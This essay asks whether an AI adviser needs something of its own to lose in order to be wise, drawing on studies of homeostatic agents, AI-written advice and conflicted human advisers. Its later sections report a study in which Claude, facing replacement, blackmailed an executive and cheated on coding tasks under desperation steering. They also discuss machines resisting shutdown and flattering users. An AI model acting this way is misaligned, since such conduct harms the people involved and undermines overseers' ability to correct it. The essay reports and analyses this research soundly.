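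At regular intervals, such as every hundred digits, the network could accept or refuse the effect of the digit in front of it. Suppose it read the digit as an 8, which would raise its learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0055. The program tested a version of the network at each rate on the last hundred digits, and the network accepted the 8 only if the higher rate produced more correct answers. Its choices therefore affected its ability to learn and depended on what it had already learned.

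The researchers then repeatedly picked two digits at random, say 0 and 9, and swapped their labels, so that every picture of a 0 now counted as a 9 and raised the learning rate instead of lowering it. For comparison, they used a network with a fixed learning rate and another whose rate varied at random. They ran each kind of network twenty times. They got similar results with pictures of clothes.

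When the labels never changed, the fixed network was the most accurate and the self-regulating network did only slightly worse. This remained true up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every hundred digits, the fixed network fell almost to the one-in-ten accuracy of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. In another test, calm periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps. The self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly when frequent swaps began, but lowered it slowly afterwards.

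Man and colleagues attribute the network's success to its having "skin in the game". But unlike the other two networks, it also tested each change before accepting it. A network that tested changes to its learning rate in the same way, whatever digit it was shown, might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't try one. They also didn't compare their network with the standard methods for adjusting learning rates.

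The network was also less vulnerable than it sounds. In the researchers' published outline of the program, the effect of a digit depends on how the network classifies it, so a network that misclassifies a 3 as an 8 gets the effect of an 8. A person who mistakes a toadstool for a mushroom can still be poisoned.

This is a very small step towards wisdom. The network regulates one number, and it can't assess whether recognising digits is worth doing. Good judgement includes adapting to change, but also knowing when to settle down again, which this network did badly.

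### Whether need leads to concern for others

A machine with needs might look after only itself. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, argued that machines must be vulnerable and empathic to avoid becoming "sociopathic robots". In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) looked at where that empathy might come from.

Their simplest simulation was modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. It has two agents, each either well fed or hungry. At each step, a well-fed agent has a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry unless it gets food. Only one agent, the possessor, can reach the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. The program scores the possessor's need as about 0.05 when it is well fed and 3 when it is hungry, and rewards the possessor for lowering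 this score.

If the possessor's score counts only its own need, passing food never raises that score. Even a well-fed possessor that passes runs a one-in-ten risk of going hungry, which lowers its expected score by about 0.3. Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's need to the possessor's score. Feeding a hungry partner now gains the possessor about 1.5, well above the expected loss of 0.3. If both are hungry, the possessor does better to eat first, since that gains 2.9.

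The trained agents behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. More surprisingly, possessors whose score depended only on their own need didn't learn to share even when they could see that their partner was hungry. In a harder version, the possessor had to carry the food along a corridor and work out the partner's condition from its outward expression. Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the possessor could only read the expression. They lasted about 2,150 steps when the partner's need also counted towards the possessor's score, and 2,600 to 2,800 when the possessor could also use what it read to choose its actions.

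So these agents helped because the researchers had made another's need count, not because they had needs of their own. In the simplest version, the possessor would still do best by feeding its partner even if its own need were deleted from the score. Its own needs did help it learn to read its partner's expressions. It first learned how its own expressions matched its own condition, and pairs survived longer when it had this training. This is a little like Haugeland's view that people understand embarrassment because they can be embarrassed, except that here learning from its own condition was only one way for the possessor to learn to read its partner.

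Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that need could still lead to care indirectly. An agent that has to survive in an unpredictable world benefits from keeping its options open, and other agents can affect many of those options. Over a long enough period, the agent should therefore benefit from keeping those others in good condition. It may also come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. In one simulation they describe, an agent rewarded for keeping its future varied gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move about, without being told to help. But it did this when the designers included the pet's states among those the agent took into account.

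Yoshida and Man's results are a problem for this argument. An agent that had food and was driven only by its own needs let its partner starve, even though the run ended for both if either stayed hungry for too long. These agents were very simple and gained little from a longer run, so more capable ones might do better. But even an agent that helps those it depends on has no such reason to help a frail old man who can do nothing for it, and care of the elderly is one of the jobs that Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind.

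### Three conditions for character

Perhaps need is only one ingredient. Marzieh Zare, a researcher at Université Laval in Quebec, accepts that language models contain representations of emotions that affect what they do. But Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that a system needs three more things before it can have character, by which she means a stable set of emotional dispositions that can be good or bad:

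- **Regulation with stakes.** Some of the system's internal conditions must affect whether it can carry on. It has to keep track of them, and they have to change what it does.
- **Continuity over time.** What has happened to the system must alter how it responds later. An assistant that looks up a record of someone's kindness has a memory of it, but it isn't grateful unless the kindness has changed how it is disposed to treat that person.
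- **A self-model.** The system needs a lasting organisation that makes certain commitments and experiences its own, and that doesn't vanish when someone gives it different instructions.

These conditions are meant to work together. A system with needs but no history would have only passing states, and if it had no needs, its history would be only stored data.

Zare follows Aristotle in linking character with practical wisdom, which she takes to include seeing what a situation calls for. Two nurses may be equally kind, but only one notices that a patient who seems cheerful is frightened. This is a sensible account of part of wisdom, but it doesn't explain why a nurse with something to lose would be better at noticing. Her three conditions concern what makes a disposition someone's own, and a foolish disposition can also be fully someone's own.

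Zare considers the objection to the first condition that, if emotions are defined by what they do, a written description of a need should be able to do the same job as a need. She answers that a system can ignore a statement that its battery is low, or a later statement can contradict it, but nothing written will keep a machine running on an empty battery. She adds that a description would count if it were equally inescapable.

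The contrast isn't quite fair, because a sentence about a low battery is more like hunger, which hunger strikers can ignore, than like starvation, which nobody can ignore forever. Real dependence is also very common, since every phone stops when its battery is empty and every chatbot stops when the power fails. Dependence matters here only if it shapes what the system does, and Zare's condition includes this requirement.

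She proposes a test that requires no robot. Researchers could give one software agent a computing budget that really runs out, only describe such a budget to another, and compare how the two plan. If they planned alike, real needs would seem to add little to judgement that a good description couldn't supply. If they planned differently, researchers would still have to check whether the agent with the real budget planned better, since people who are running out of money often plan worse.

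### Whose needs they would be

A thermostat also regulates something, but nobody thinks it cares about the temperature. Jonas could answer that it regulates the room rather than itself. When it fails, the people in the room get cold but the thermostat is undamaged. But suppose an engineer builds a thermostat whose circuits crack when the room freezes. Failing to keep the room warm would then make it less able to do so, which is roughly how Yoshida and Man define vulnerability, yet it still seems absurd to say that this thermostat cares whether the room freezes.

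Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, suggests what may be missing by imagining an AI that looks after the servers it runs on. A failing server would have to bother the AI, and repairing the server would have to be the easiest way to stop it from being bothered. Tracking the servers' condition, however accurately, wouldn't be enough. A thermostat doesn't meet this standard, because a match held under its sensor turns off the heating just as a warm room does. Spivak admits that he doesn't know how to specify what would meet it. Zare could add that the thermostat has no history and no model of itself. These are reasonable grounds for excluding thermostats, but they also imply that making a machine breakable and self-regulating isn't enough to make it care.

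Another worry is that needs installed by engineers are no more the machine's own than any other goal they give it. Man and Damasio hoped that a robot would discover its values for itself, but somebody still decides what counts as damage. In the digit experiment, the researchers decided that an 8 would raise the learning rate, and they could have reversed this by changing a line of code. But people don't choose to need water either, and a need, like a conscience, can be someone's own even if it came from elsewhere. It is harder to say who is worse off when a machine's need isn't met. If a warehouse robot tears its gripper, the company has to pay for a new one. Jonas's critics and defenders would disagree about whether the tear is also bad *for the robot*, and installing the need doesn't settle that.

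Loss is different for machines because they can be copied. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal only if it can enter a state that it can't recover from and that nobody outside resets. Suppose a truck crushes a nursing robot on Thursday, and engineers load Wednesday's backup into a new body. The robot has lost a day of memories, perhaps including a promise to a patient, so it is vulnerable, but it hasn't died in any ordinary sense.

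Engineers could make the nursing robot mortal by keeping no backups. According to the editor Peter Boltuc in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2016), Jordi Vallverdú and Max Talanov go further and argue that humanoid robots should age and understand that their time is limited. They think a robot without such a limit would fail to be humanlike in an important way, which is different from failing to be wise. Boltuc wonders whether someone might instead design a network that kept improving for thousands of years. Deleting the backup seems unlikely to improve the nursing robot's judgement, because it would have the same information about its patients either way.

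### The danger of self-preservation

A system that protects itself can be dangerous to other people, and Man and colleagues raise this risk themselves for robots optimised for self-preservation. In 2019, Man and Damasio proposed giving machines more feelings, so that they would understand the interests of others and empathise with them. The food-sharing results make this less reassuring, because agents that could read their partner's need still let it go hungry. Understanding wasn't enough. Empathy had to be built in separately, and the designers had to choose whose needs would count and how much.

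Zare concedes that having stakes doesn't give a system good values, and that the same structure that would allow it to be virtuous would also allow it to be vicious, with stable dispositions towards deception, domination or excessive self-preservation. She concludes that people must not let a machine's own needs define what is good. Spivak similarly uses the example of Hitler, who cared a great deal about his project, to show that caring doesn't make someone good.

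Christov-Moore and colleagues also accept that a machine motivated to persist might resist correction or shutdown. They reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that one which has learned that some losses are permanent should be wary of drastic actions. They offer no experiment that compares the two dangers. It is plausible that such a machine would be careful about its own losses, but it might still take risks with other people's, as a man terrified of losing his savings may gamble with somebody else's.

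Self-preservation could also bias a machine's advice, even without open conflict. Suppose a family asks their father's care robot whether he should move to a nursing home, and the robot will be scrapped if he does. A robot that needs to keep running might understand his loneliness better than one with no needs, but it would also have a reason to conclude that he is better off at home.

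## A language model advising on a family quarrel: the functional account of wisdom

A language model advising on a family quarrel apparently loses nothing, whatever the family decides, unlike a care robot that its owners may scrap. On the functional account of wisdom, the model can still be wise, because anything that reliably performs the functions of wisdom is wise, regardless of what it is made of or has to lose.

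*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes what that work might be. In one example, Willa's children are bitterly arguing about money. She draws on her life experience to explain why they should compromise now and protect their relationship in the long run. To put a language model in her place, suppose that Willa once gave her son Tom $20,000 towards a house, and that her daughter Ruth thinks his inheritance should shrink by the same amount. Ruth tells a chatbot the whole story and asks what she should do.

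### Rules of thumb and how to manage them

Johnson and colleagues think people need wisdom because there are many problems they can't solve by calculation. Ruth can't measure $20,000 and her brother's affection in the same units. In other cases nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the choice will change what the person wants, or the situation is unlike any they have faced before. Sometimes a calculation would work in principle but take far too long.

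People rely on what the researchers call object-level strategies. Many of these are rules of thumb, such as "put family first", which need little information and often work well. People also build a story about how the situation arose and where it might lead, or use a formal procedure, such as a cardiologist's risk score. But the strategies can conflict. Ruth would drop the matter if she followed "put family first" and press it if she followed "don't let people take advantage of you".

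So a wise person also needs metacognitive strategies, which are ways of managing her own thinking. She uses them to gather the information a rule of thumb requires, choose between conflicting rules, and check that the result makes sense. Willa, for instance, would question her usual advice to compromise if one child were exploiting the other. Johnson and colleagues emphasize intellectual humility (knowing what one doesn't know) and seeking out and balancing other people's viewpoints. A good adviser would ask Ruth whether the money was a gift or a loan, what Tom thinks he owes, and whether Willa ever paid for anything comparable for her.

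Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, defend a similar view. They think practical wisdom combines broad knowledge and skill with an awareness of one's own limits, and treat it as a set of components that psychologists can measure separately. A tennis player might be wiser about her forehand than about her backhand. The philosopher Jason Swartwood objected that nobody can measure the components of wisdom without first knowing what counts as success at it. Karlan and Allen reply that wisdom is just these components. But researchers need some reason to count humility as a component but not persuasiveness, and the obvious reason is that humility helps people decide well.

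The argument for a wise machine is then short:

1. Wisdom consists of strategies for problems that defeat calculation, together with skill in managing those strategies.
2. A being can have the strategies and the skill without being able to die or be harmed.
3. Therefore, a being that can't die or be harmed can be wise.

Johnson and colleagues defend something close to the first premise, and they never mention death or harm to the adviser. They don't argue for the second premise, but it is hard to see why asking for Tom's side of the story would require a body or a lifespan. Willa drew on her own life, but on this account experience is mainly how people acquire their rules of thumb. The researchers suggest that machines could acquire theirs partly by learning from others.

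### Where concern for others comes from

As Johnson and colleagues grant, the first premise leaves out concern for others and the common good, which most psychological models of wisdom include. The Berlin Wisdom Model describes wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life, and the MORE Model stresses resources, such as openness, that help people cope with hardship. Robert Sternberg's balance theory, which *Longitudinal Association Between Mindfulness and Wisdom* summarises, puts more weight on ethics. In his view, wise people balance their own interests against those of others and of society, over the short and long term, for the common good. Karlan and Allen find so little agreement about how much morality belongs in the concept of wisdom that they decline to take a side.

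An account of wisdom can hardly leave out concern altogether. A con man could befriend both Ruth and Tom, ask excellent questions, know the limits of his knowledge and understand each of them better than they understand each other, and use all this to get the $20,000 for himself. He would have every skill on the list, but Aristotle would call him clever rather than wise.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that self-interest may explain why wisdom and concern go together. People deal with the same partners repeatedly, and others notice how they behave, so even a selfish person often does best by putting the common good first. This plausibly explains how concern became useful to human beings, but it explains less well what keeps a wise person's concern going. If Willa is on her deathbed, she will have no further dealings with her children and has little use for a good reputation, yet nobody would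 expect her to start giving them worse advice.

The researchers say that a wise AI might be more cooperative and more responsive to others, because people who manage their own thinking well tend to be. But if self-interest links these traits in people, there is no reason to expect the same link in a system with no interests. Johnson and colleagues mention a related gap when they discuss promises. Shame and guilt discourage people from letting one another down, and an AI may not share these emotions.

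A model with nothing at stake would need another source of concern for Ruth. The company that runs the chatbot has interests, but it wants Ruth to come back, and she may come back most readily to an adviser who always agrees with her. A better candidate is training that builds in concern directly. People probably evolved to care about others because it benefited them, but they now jump into rivers to save strangers who can never return the favor. Similarly, training might give a model a steady tendency to act for Ruth's good even though nothing happens to the model if it fails. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents shared food because the researchers had designed them to give weight to a partner's need, and this didn't require the agents to have hunger of their own. So a system without interests could have concern, at least in the sense of what it notices and does. But somebody has to build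 that concern in, and users need some way to tell whether it is there.

### Tests of wise reasoning

Tests of several skills on Johnson and colleagues' list have produced uneven results. Models seem good at collecting viewpoints. In *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025), GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 combined more points of view than people did when discussing ambiguous cases of sexism.

*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to Willa's. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, wrote compromises between people with opposing views about places they shared. The best method, which beat asking the model to reason step by step, was to score each draft for how well it empathised with each side and let the model revise it. The score came from outside the model and partly served the purpose a mediator's sympathy might serve,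 so here at least the writer didn't need empathy of its own.

Models do less well at knowing themselves. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compares 18 models with three groups of people on 15 cognitive functions, and the models tended to lag behind in metacognition and self-awareness. They are much better at sounding humble. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), models and human experts assessed cases of neurodevelopmental disorder and filled in a questionnaire about intellectual humility. The models averaged 41 points and the experts 29, but the models' greater humility didn't make their judgements any more coherent. (The humbler experts weren't more consistent than their colleagues either, which should worry psychologists who measure human wisdom with questionnaires.)

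Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) explicitly tested practical wisdom in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*. They had nine families of models rank five possible responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas, then compared the rankings with reference orderings for practical wisdom and four other virtues. The models' rankings were about 90% consistent from one run to the next. But a model that can pick the wise response from a list might not think of it when Ruth asks for advice.

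Famous dilemmas are an even weaker test. According to *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), models recognised them at once and may have been repeating well-rehearsed summaries. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using new, detailed scenarios and having judges score the reasoning as well as the answer. They worry that rewarding only good answers in training could produce a system that imitates a wise person's decisions without being wise. A functionalist might ask what is missing if the imitation is reliable. The best reply is that a system that is right for the wrong reasons will probably go wrong when the situation changes, which a functionalist can accept.

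### Comparing models' advice with people's

Other researchers have asked people to judge the advice itself rather than the components of wisdom. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4 write its own replies, using one of Appiah's as a guide to style. The judges were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 17 experts, mostly academics and clergy. None of them knew whether Appiah or GPT-4 had written a given reply.

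When judges rated replies one at a time, they scored the model and Appiah about equally. When they chose between the two, they preferred the model's reply 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them made this comparison, so that result could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, with 642 people, 73% of those who hadn't seen any advice said they would rather hear from a human expert. Among those who read both replies, 53% preferred Appiah's when the authors were named, and 46% did when they weren't. The advice was the same in both cases, so the label affected how willing people were to heed it, not how good it was.

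GPT-4o had already done better than this in a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues. Scientific American reports that 900 people rated its advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, though Gary Marcus urged caution about such results. According to The Decoder, the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Some of Appiah's columns used in the study may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using only columns that appeared after GPT-4's release.

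In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested advice on more ordinary troubles, using 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. The judges were 161 people who gave advice at work, such as teachers, recruiters and counsellors. Each read two requests, along with two popular human replies and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to each request, without being told the source. The judges ranked both models above the top human reply. The gap widened when they imagined someone following the advice for several months.

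Part of this advantage comes from presentation. In a follow-up, a model lightly edited the best human replies, and 49 new judges ranked the edited versions first overall, ahead of edited replies by GPT-4o. The GPT-4o replies still ranked first for long-term benefit. The editing also made the human replies nearly three times as long. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes similar results in an earlier study to writing style.

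These comparisons are good evidence that models can write advice that sensible people, including some with relevant training, consider at least as good as an expert columnist's. All the models tested now have stronger successors. But the judges were reading about strangers, and nobody found out what happened to anyone who took the advice, so an adviser who was good at *seeming* wise would have done just as well.

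### Flattery

Ruth's question is harder than most of these because she is on one side of the quarrel. Anthropic found that Claude agreed too readily in a quarter of conversations about relationships. If a chatbot tells Ruth that her brother Tom is being selfish, she may be pleased but end up estranged from him. A friend who cared about her would be willing to disagree with her, even if it annoyed her.

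So flattery may be a failure of concern, but training could also explain it. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that people who rate models' answers tend to prefer those that match their own views, and companies train models on such ratings. Approval is a poor substitute for concern, but in a system with no interests it can take the role that Johnson and colleagues gave to self-interest.

Removing flattery doesn't necessarily make a model a better adviser, though. Kumar and colleagues' judges thought GPT-5 was slightly less eager to please than GPT-4o, but rated GPT-4o a little higher on almost everything else.

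### Changing the emotion concepts inside Claude

A study of Claude's internal workings gives a closer view of what might stand in for concern. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who felt that emotion. To find the pattern characteristic of desperation, for example, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about desperation and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They could then add this pattern to the model's activity, or subtract it, while the model did something else, a technique called steering.

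In one test, the model played an email assistant at a company. It learned that another AI was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it tried to blackmail him 22% of the time. Steering it toward desperation raised the figure to 72%, and steering it toward calm lowered it to zero. Desperation also made the model much more likely to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly, sometimes without any trace of emotion in what it wrote.

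This was a controlled experiment, unlike Elliot's brain damage. The researchers changed the strength of an emotion concept while keeping the facts of the situation the same, and the model's conduct got better or worse. So something in Claude guides its choices roughly as feelings guide ours. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply the model feels anything.

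*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a doubt about whether the patterns represent emotions or only the vocabulary that goes with them, since simple statistics about which words occur together can reproduce some of the evidence for emotions. This doubt doesn't affect the steering results, which show that the patterns change what the model does.

The blackmail test is a problem for the view that a being judges better when it fears its own end. When steered towards desperation, the model wrote that threatening the executive was its "only chance to survive", and its judgement was terrible. But when the researchers reduced its nervousness, the model blackmailed the executive more often and gave confident moral excuses for it. The scenario was artificial and the steering was strong, so the percentages are weak evidence of how Claude behaves with families.

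The experiments on flattery are closer to Ruth's case. Adding the patterns for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to give in to users who were wrong, even though calm had prevented the blackmail. Removing these patterns made the model flatter less but also made it harsher. Evidently a wise adviser needs more than a lot of warmth. Zare observes that an emotion can be appropriate to its situation but can't be accurate in the way a belief can, and nobody has yet found a pattern inside a model for matching emotion to situation.

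### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to laying down strict rules. By good values it means genuine care for others, combined with the practical wisdom to apply that care in real situations. Like most of the psychologists, then, Anthropic doesn't expect skill in reasoning to supply that care.

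The constitution also says that Claude may remember nothing from one conversation to the next and that many copies of it can run at once. Anthropic asks it to think afresh about what memory and continuity mean for something like itself, without assuming that its case must be like a human's. Anthropic commits to keeping the files of the models it has released for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases, and asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to retrain it or shut it down. Anthropic evidently doesn't think that a model must dread its own end to be wise. But the document sets out a company's aims for its product, so it isn't evidence that Claude has the care or wisdom it describes.

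### The case for a living adviser

Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues, in *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?*, think the whole project is mistaken. They argue that language models know the world only through documents people have written, and so work with meaning "borrowed" from humans. Like Jonas, they think things matter to a living body because its survival is precarious. They add that a wise person is open to being changed by what she meets, a relationship they call "resonance", a term from the sociologist Hartmut Rosa. They also think a system trained on the past can't cope with a future unlike that past.

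The survey gives little support to the claim that nobody is wise without resonance. Respondents completed the sentence "I perceive resonance...", and their answers mentioned nature, empathy, personal growth and belonging. The paper concludes from these answers that resonance is closely linked to wisdom, but the question was about resonance, so the answers can't show that wisdom requires it.

One of Peschl and colleagues' own examples suggests that wisdom can be passed on in words. They describe how, in ancient Egypt, an old father close to death would pass on what he knew to his son as instruction. The son, at the start of his active life, received in words what his father had taken decades to learn. If that could make him wiser, then learning from other people's words doesn't prevent wisdom. Peschl and colleagues could reply that the son had a life in which to try out the advice, which is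 a fair point about how *he* would become wise.

As Zare reports, Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argued in 2022 that robots can't literally be virtuous because they lack right feeling, choice and practical wisdom. This is a stronger objection for anyone who accepts Aristotle's view that the wise must be good and that good people feel as they should. Like Haugeland's claim about understanding, it concerns what a machine is, so good advice wouldn't refute it. But neither this argument nor Peschl and colleagues' requires the adviser to be mortal. The first requires right feeling, which the immortal Calypso could have, and the second requires a body that can be harmed.

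### What would divide the two sides

Both sides can explain why GPT-4 writes a good newspaper column. They should disagree about how well a model advises people with new kinds of trouble, where Peschl and colleagues expect it to fail, and people who want to hear the wrong thing.

A useful experiment would recruit families with real quarrels about money and randomly assign them to a language model or an experienced human mediator. Both could give their advice as text, so that nobody knew which adviser they had. The adviser would hear from everyone involved. A year later, researchers would ask people in Tom's position as well as Ruth's whether they still spoke to each other and whether the settlement had been fair. Some of the quarrels should involve arrangements so new that little has been written about them.

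Researchers could help show what concern contributes by using steering to weaken the "loving" pattern while a model advised the families, then checking whether the advice got worse or only changed in tone. If the model stopped asking about Tom, something like care had been guiding its judgement. If it gave equally good advice more curtly, the functional account would not need that kind of care.

If the models did as well as the mediators, Peschl and colleagues could still say that the models weren't wise, but they would have to give up the claim that an adviser without a living body can't cope with a future unlike the past. If the models did worse, that result alone wouldn't show why, because they differ from human mediators in lacking a body, a past, lasting memories and a death to come. Researchers would have to vary these separately, perhaps starting with a model that remembered the same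 family for years, before they could blame the bad advice on the model having nothing to lose.

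## The adviser who does not share the risk: borrowed stakes

Like a language model, a human adviser can have nothing to lose. Suppose Martin, who is sixty-two, has a small, slow-growing prostate cancer. Removing the prostate would probably end the danger, but it might leave him incontinent or impotent. He could instead have regular tests, and have the operation only if the cancer grows. His doctor is a woman, so she will never need this operation. If it goes wrong, Martin, not his doctor, will have to live with the result.

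Nobody thinks this disqualifies her. She learns from Martin that his father died of the same disease and that he lies awake thinking about it, but also that he remarried last year. Another man with the same scan might forget about the cancer between tests, and she would advise him differently, because she bases her advice on what each patient stands to lose.

### What the doctor has to bring

The adviser may still need something of her own at stake, such as a reputation. But suppose she is retiring on Friday and moving abroad, where no complaint will reach her. Her advice on Thursday ought to be as good as it was last year. Concern for reputation makes some careless doctors more careful, but it can also distort their advice. A surgeon who worries about his success rate may turn away the difficult patients who need him most.

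The capacity for regret has more to do with judgement. Regret is one way to learn from mistakes, but people can learn the wrong lesson from it. A doctor who reassured a man and later saw him come back with cancer in his bones will probably ask more questions next time, but she may also start recommending surgery to everybody.

Concern for the patient is the hardest to do without. If the doctor didn't care at all what happened to Martin, it is hard to see why she would ask about his father. She doesn't have to like him, and even if she finds him tiresome, she may ask the same questions out of pride in her work. But she needs something that keeps her working for his good, and in human beings this is nearly always concern of some kind.

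Sharing his illness might even be a drawback. A male colleague who had the operation and is glad he did could easily assume Martin would be glad too.

### Money on the answer

An adviser's own stakes can also make her advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had 147 students either estimate the value of the coins in six jars or advise the estimators. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, less for a worse guess, and nothing for a guess off by more than $5.

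Some advisers earned money on the same terms as the estimators, so they shared the estimators' risk. The rest earned more the further the estimator's guess was *above* the true value, up to $5.50. For some of these advisers, a note in large bold type told the estimator about the arrangement. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, his doctoral dissertation of the same name, gives the averages:

| | Pay for accuracy | Pay for high guesses, hidden | Pay for high guesses, disclosed |
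|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The private estimates are what advisers thought a jar was really worth, and advisers earned a bonus for accuracy. The three groups' private estimates didn't differ significantly. So the advisers who wanted high guesses seem to have judged the jars about as well as the others and then, because of the money, told the estimators something else.

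Disclosure made things worse because estimators who knew about the conflict of interest moved only about $2.50 further from the advice on average, while the advice itself had gone up by $4. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure: they want to make up for the distrust they expect, and they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

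In a second experiment, 261 people advised on or estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden interest in high estimates suggested $236,000, and those whose interest was disclosed suggested $255,000. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure does harm overall. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

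The coin experiment shows that it is bad to have an adviser whose interests conflict with yours. It doesn't show that the best adviser has no interests, because every adviser had money at stake. Having an adviser who shared their risk didn't help estimators much. Their errors were as large as those of estimators whose advisers had a hidden conflict, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the conflicted advisers' exaggeration happened to offset some of this.

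Linnainmaa and colleagues found that some financial advisers invest their own savings in the same expensive funds they recommend. Their advice is bad even though they share their clients' risk.

### Where a machine could get its stakes

Suppose Martin can't sleep and asks a language model his question. The model has no prostate and earns no fee, but it could draw on other people's stakes in several ways, some more helpful to him than others.

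The model's training text probably includes many accounts by men who have had this operation. If many of them wrote that incontinence was harder to live with than they had expected, the model can pass this on, and a busy surgeon might not. But the men who write about their operations may be mostly those whose went badly. And Martin can learn from their accounts only what tends to matter to men in his position.

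Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) argues that people should not trust software with life-and-death decisions, because human intelligence comes from living with limits: "If we get things wrong, we die." This is true of a climber choosing a handhold, but if Martin's doctor gets things wrong, Martin dies. Like the software, she has to understand a danger she isn't in herself.

Martin can also tell the model what he cares about. This is closest to what the doctor does, and it doesn't require the model to agree with Martin. He may be hoping to hear that he should operate at once when he most wants to stop being afraid, and there may be safer ways to manage the fear. In an experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people reading advice on dilemmas favoured an AI adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from theirs. However, the researchers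 measured only which adviser people chose, not whether anyone reconsidered.

This way of borrowing depends on what Martin is willing to say. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by Eric So and colleagues. The participants thought human advisers were more competent, but they were more willing to tell an AI about embarrassing financial matters, such as frivolous spending, because it wouldn't judge them. If the same is true of impotence, Martin may tell the model something he has kept from his doctor, and get better advice because the model is outside his social world.

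Finally, the hospital or company that runs the model may have to pay for its mistakes, which gives it a reason to test the model carefully. But *Artificial intelligence in primary care* points out that nobody can hold an AI system itself liable, and that the law is unclear about who else is responsible. If an AI tool classes a patient's chest pain as non-urgent and he then has a heart attack, the blame might fall on the clinician, the developer or the institution that bought the tool. Even if liability were clear, the company's interests would match Martin's only roughly. A company that feared lawsuits could have its model tell every man to see a doctor, which would protect the company without helping Martin decide.

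Companies also have other interests, and a chatbot can serve them without having any of its own. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two providers of the same index fund. Suppose provider A takes $1 from each payment and 10% of the final value, while B takes $5 and 4%. For someone who pays in $50 at a time, A is better, because $49 × 0.9 = $44.10 and $45 × 0.96 = $43.20. For someone who pays in $100, B is better, with $91.20 against $89.10. The better provider for a given payment is the same whatever the market does, but few people would see which one it is at a glance.

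A random draw decided which provider the chatbot would promote. When it promoted the better one, the share of people choosing correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people who had no advice. When it promoted the worse one, the share was 29.3 points lower. In another version, the chatbot came from a "bank", played by a participant who earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider. The investors knew this, but the chatbot influenced them just as much. Human advisers working for a commission also swayed people, but less. So Martin can't infer that a model is impartial because it has nothing to gain itself.

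What Martin says about himself is the most useful thing for the model to borrow in answering his question, and other men's accounts can suggest what he has forgotten to mention. The company's liability may make the model more reliable, but it provides no information about whether Martin would rather live with the cancer or with the effects of the operation.

### Whether a borrower has to care

A follower of Haugeland would object that a model can't borrow someone's stakes if it doesn't care. When a doctor takes on Martin's concerns, they begin to matter to her, and she may ring a colleague about his scan on her way home. A thermometer registers his fever without sharing his wish to get well. On this view, the doctor's borrowed stakes are real and a model's are only a figure of speech.

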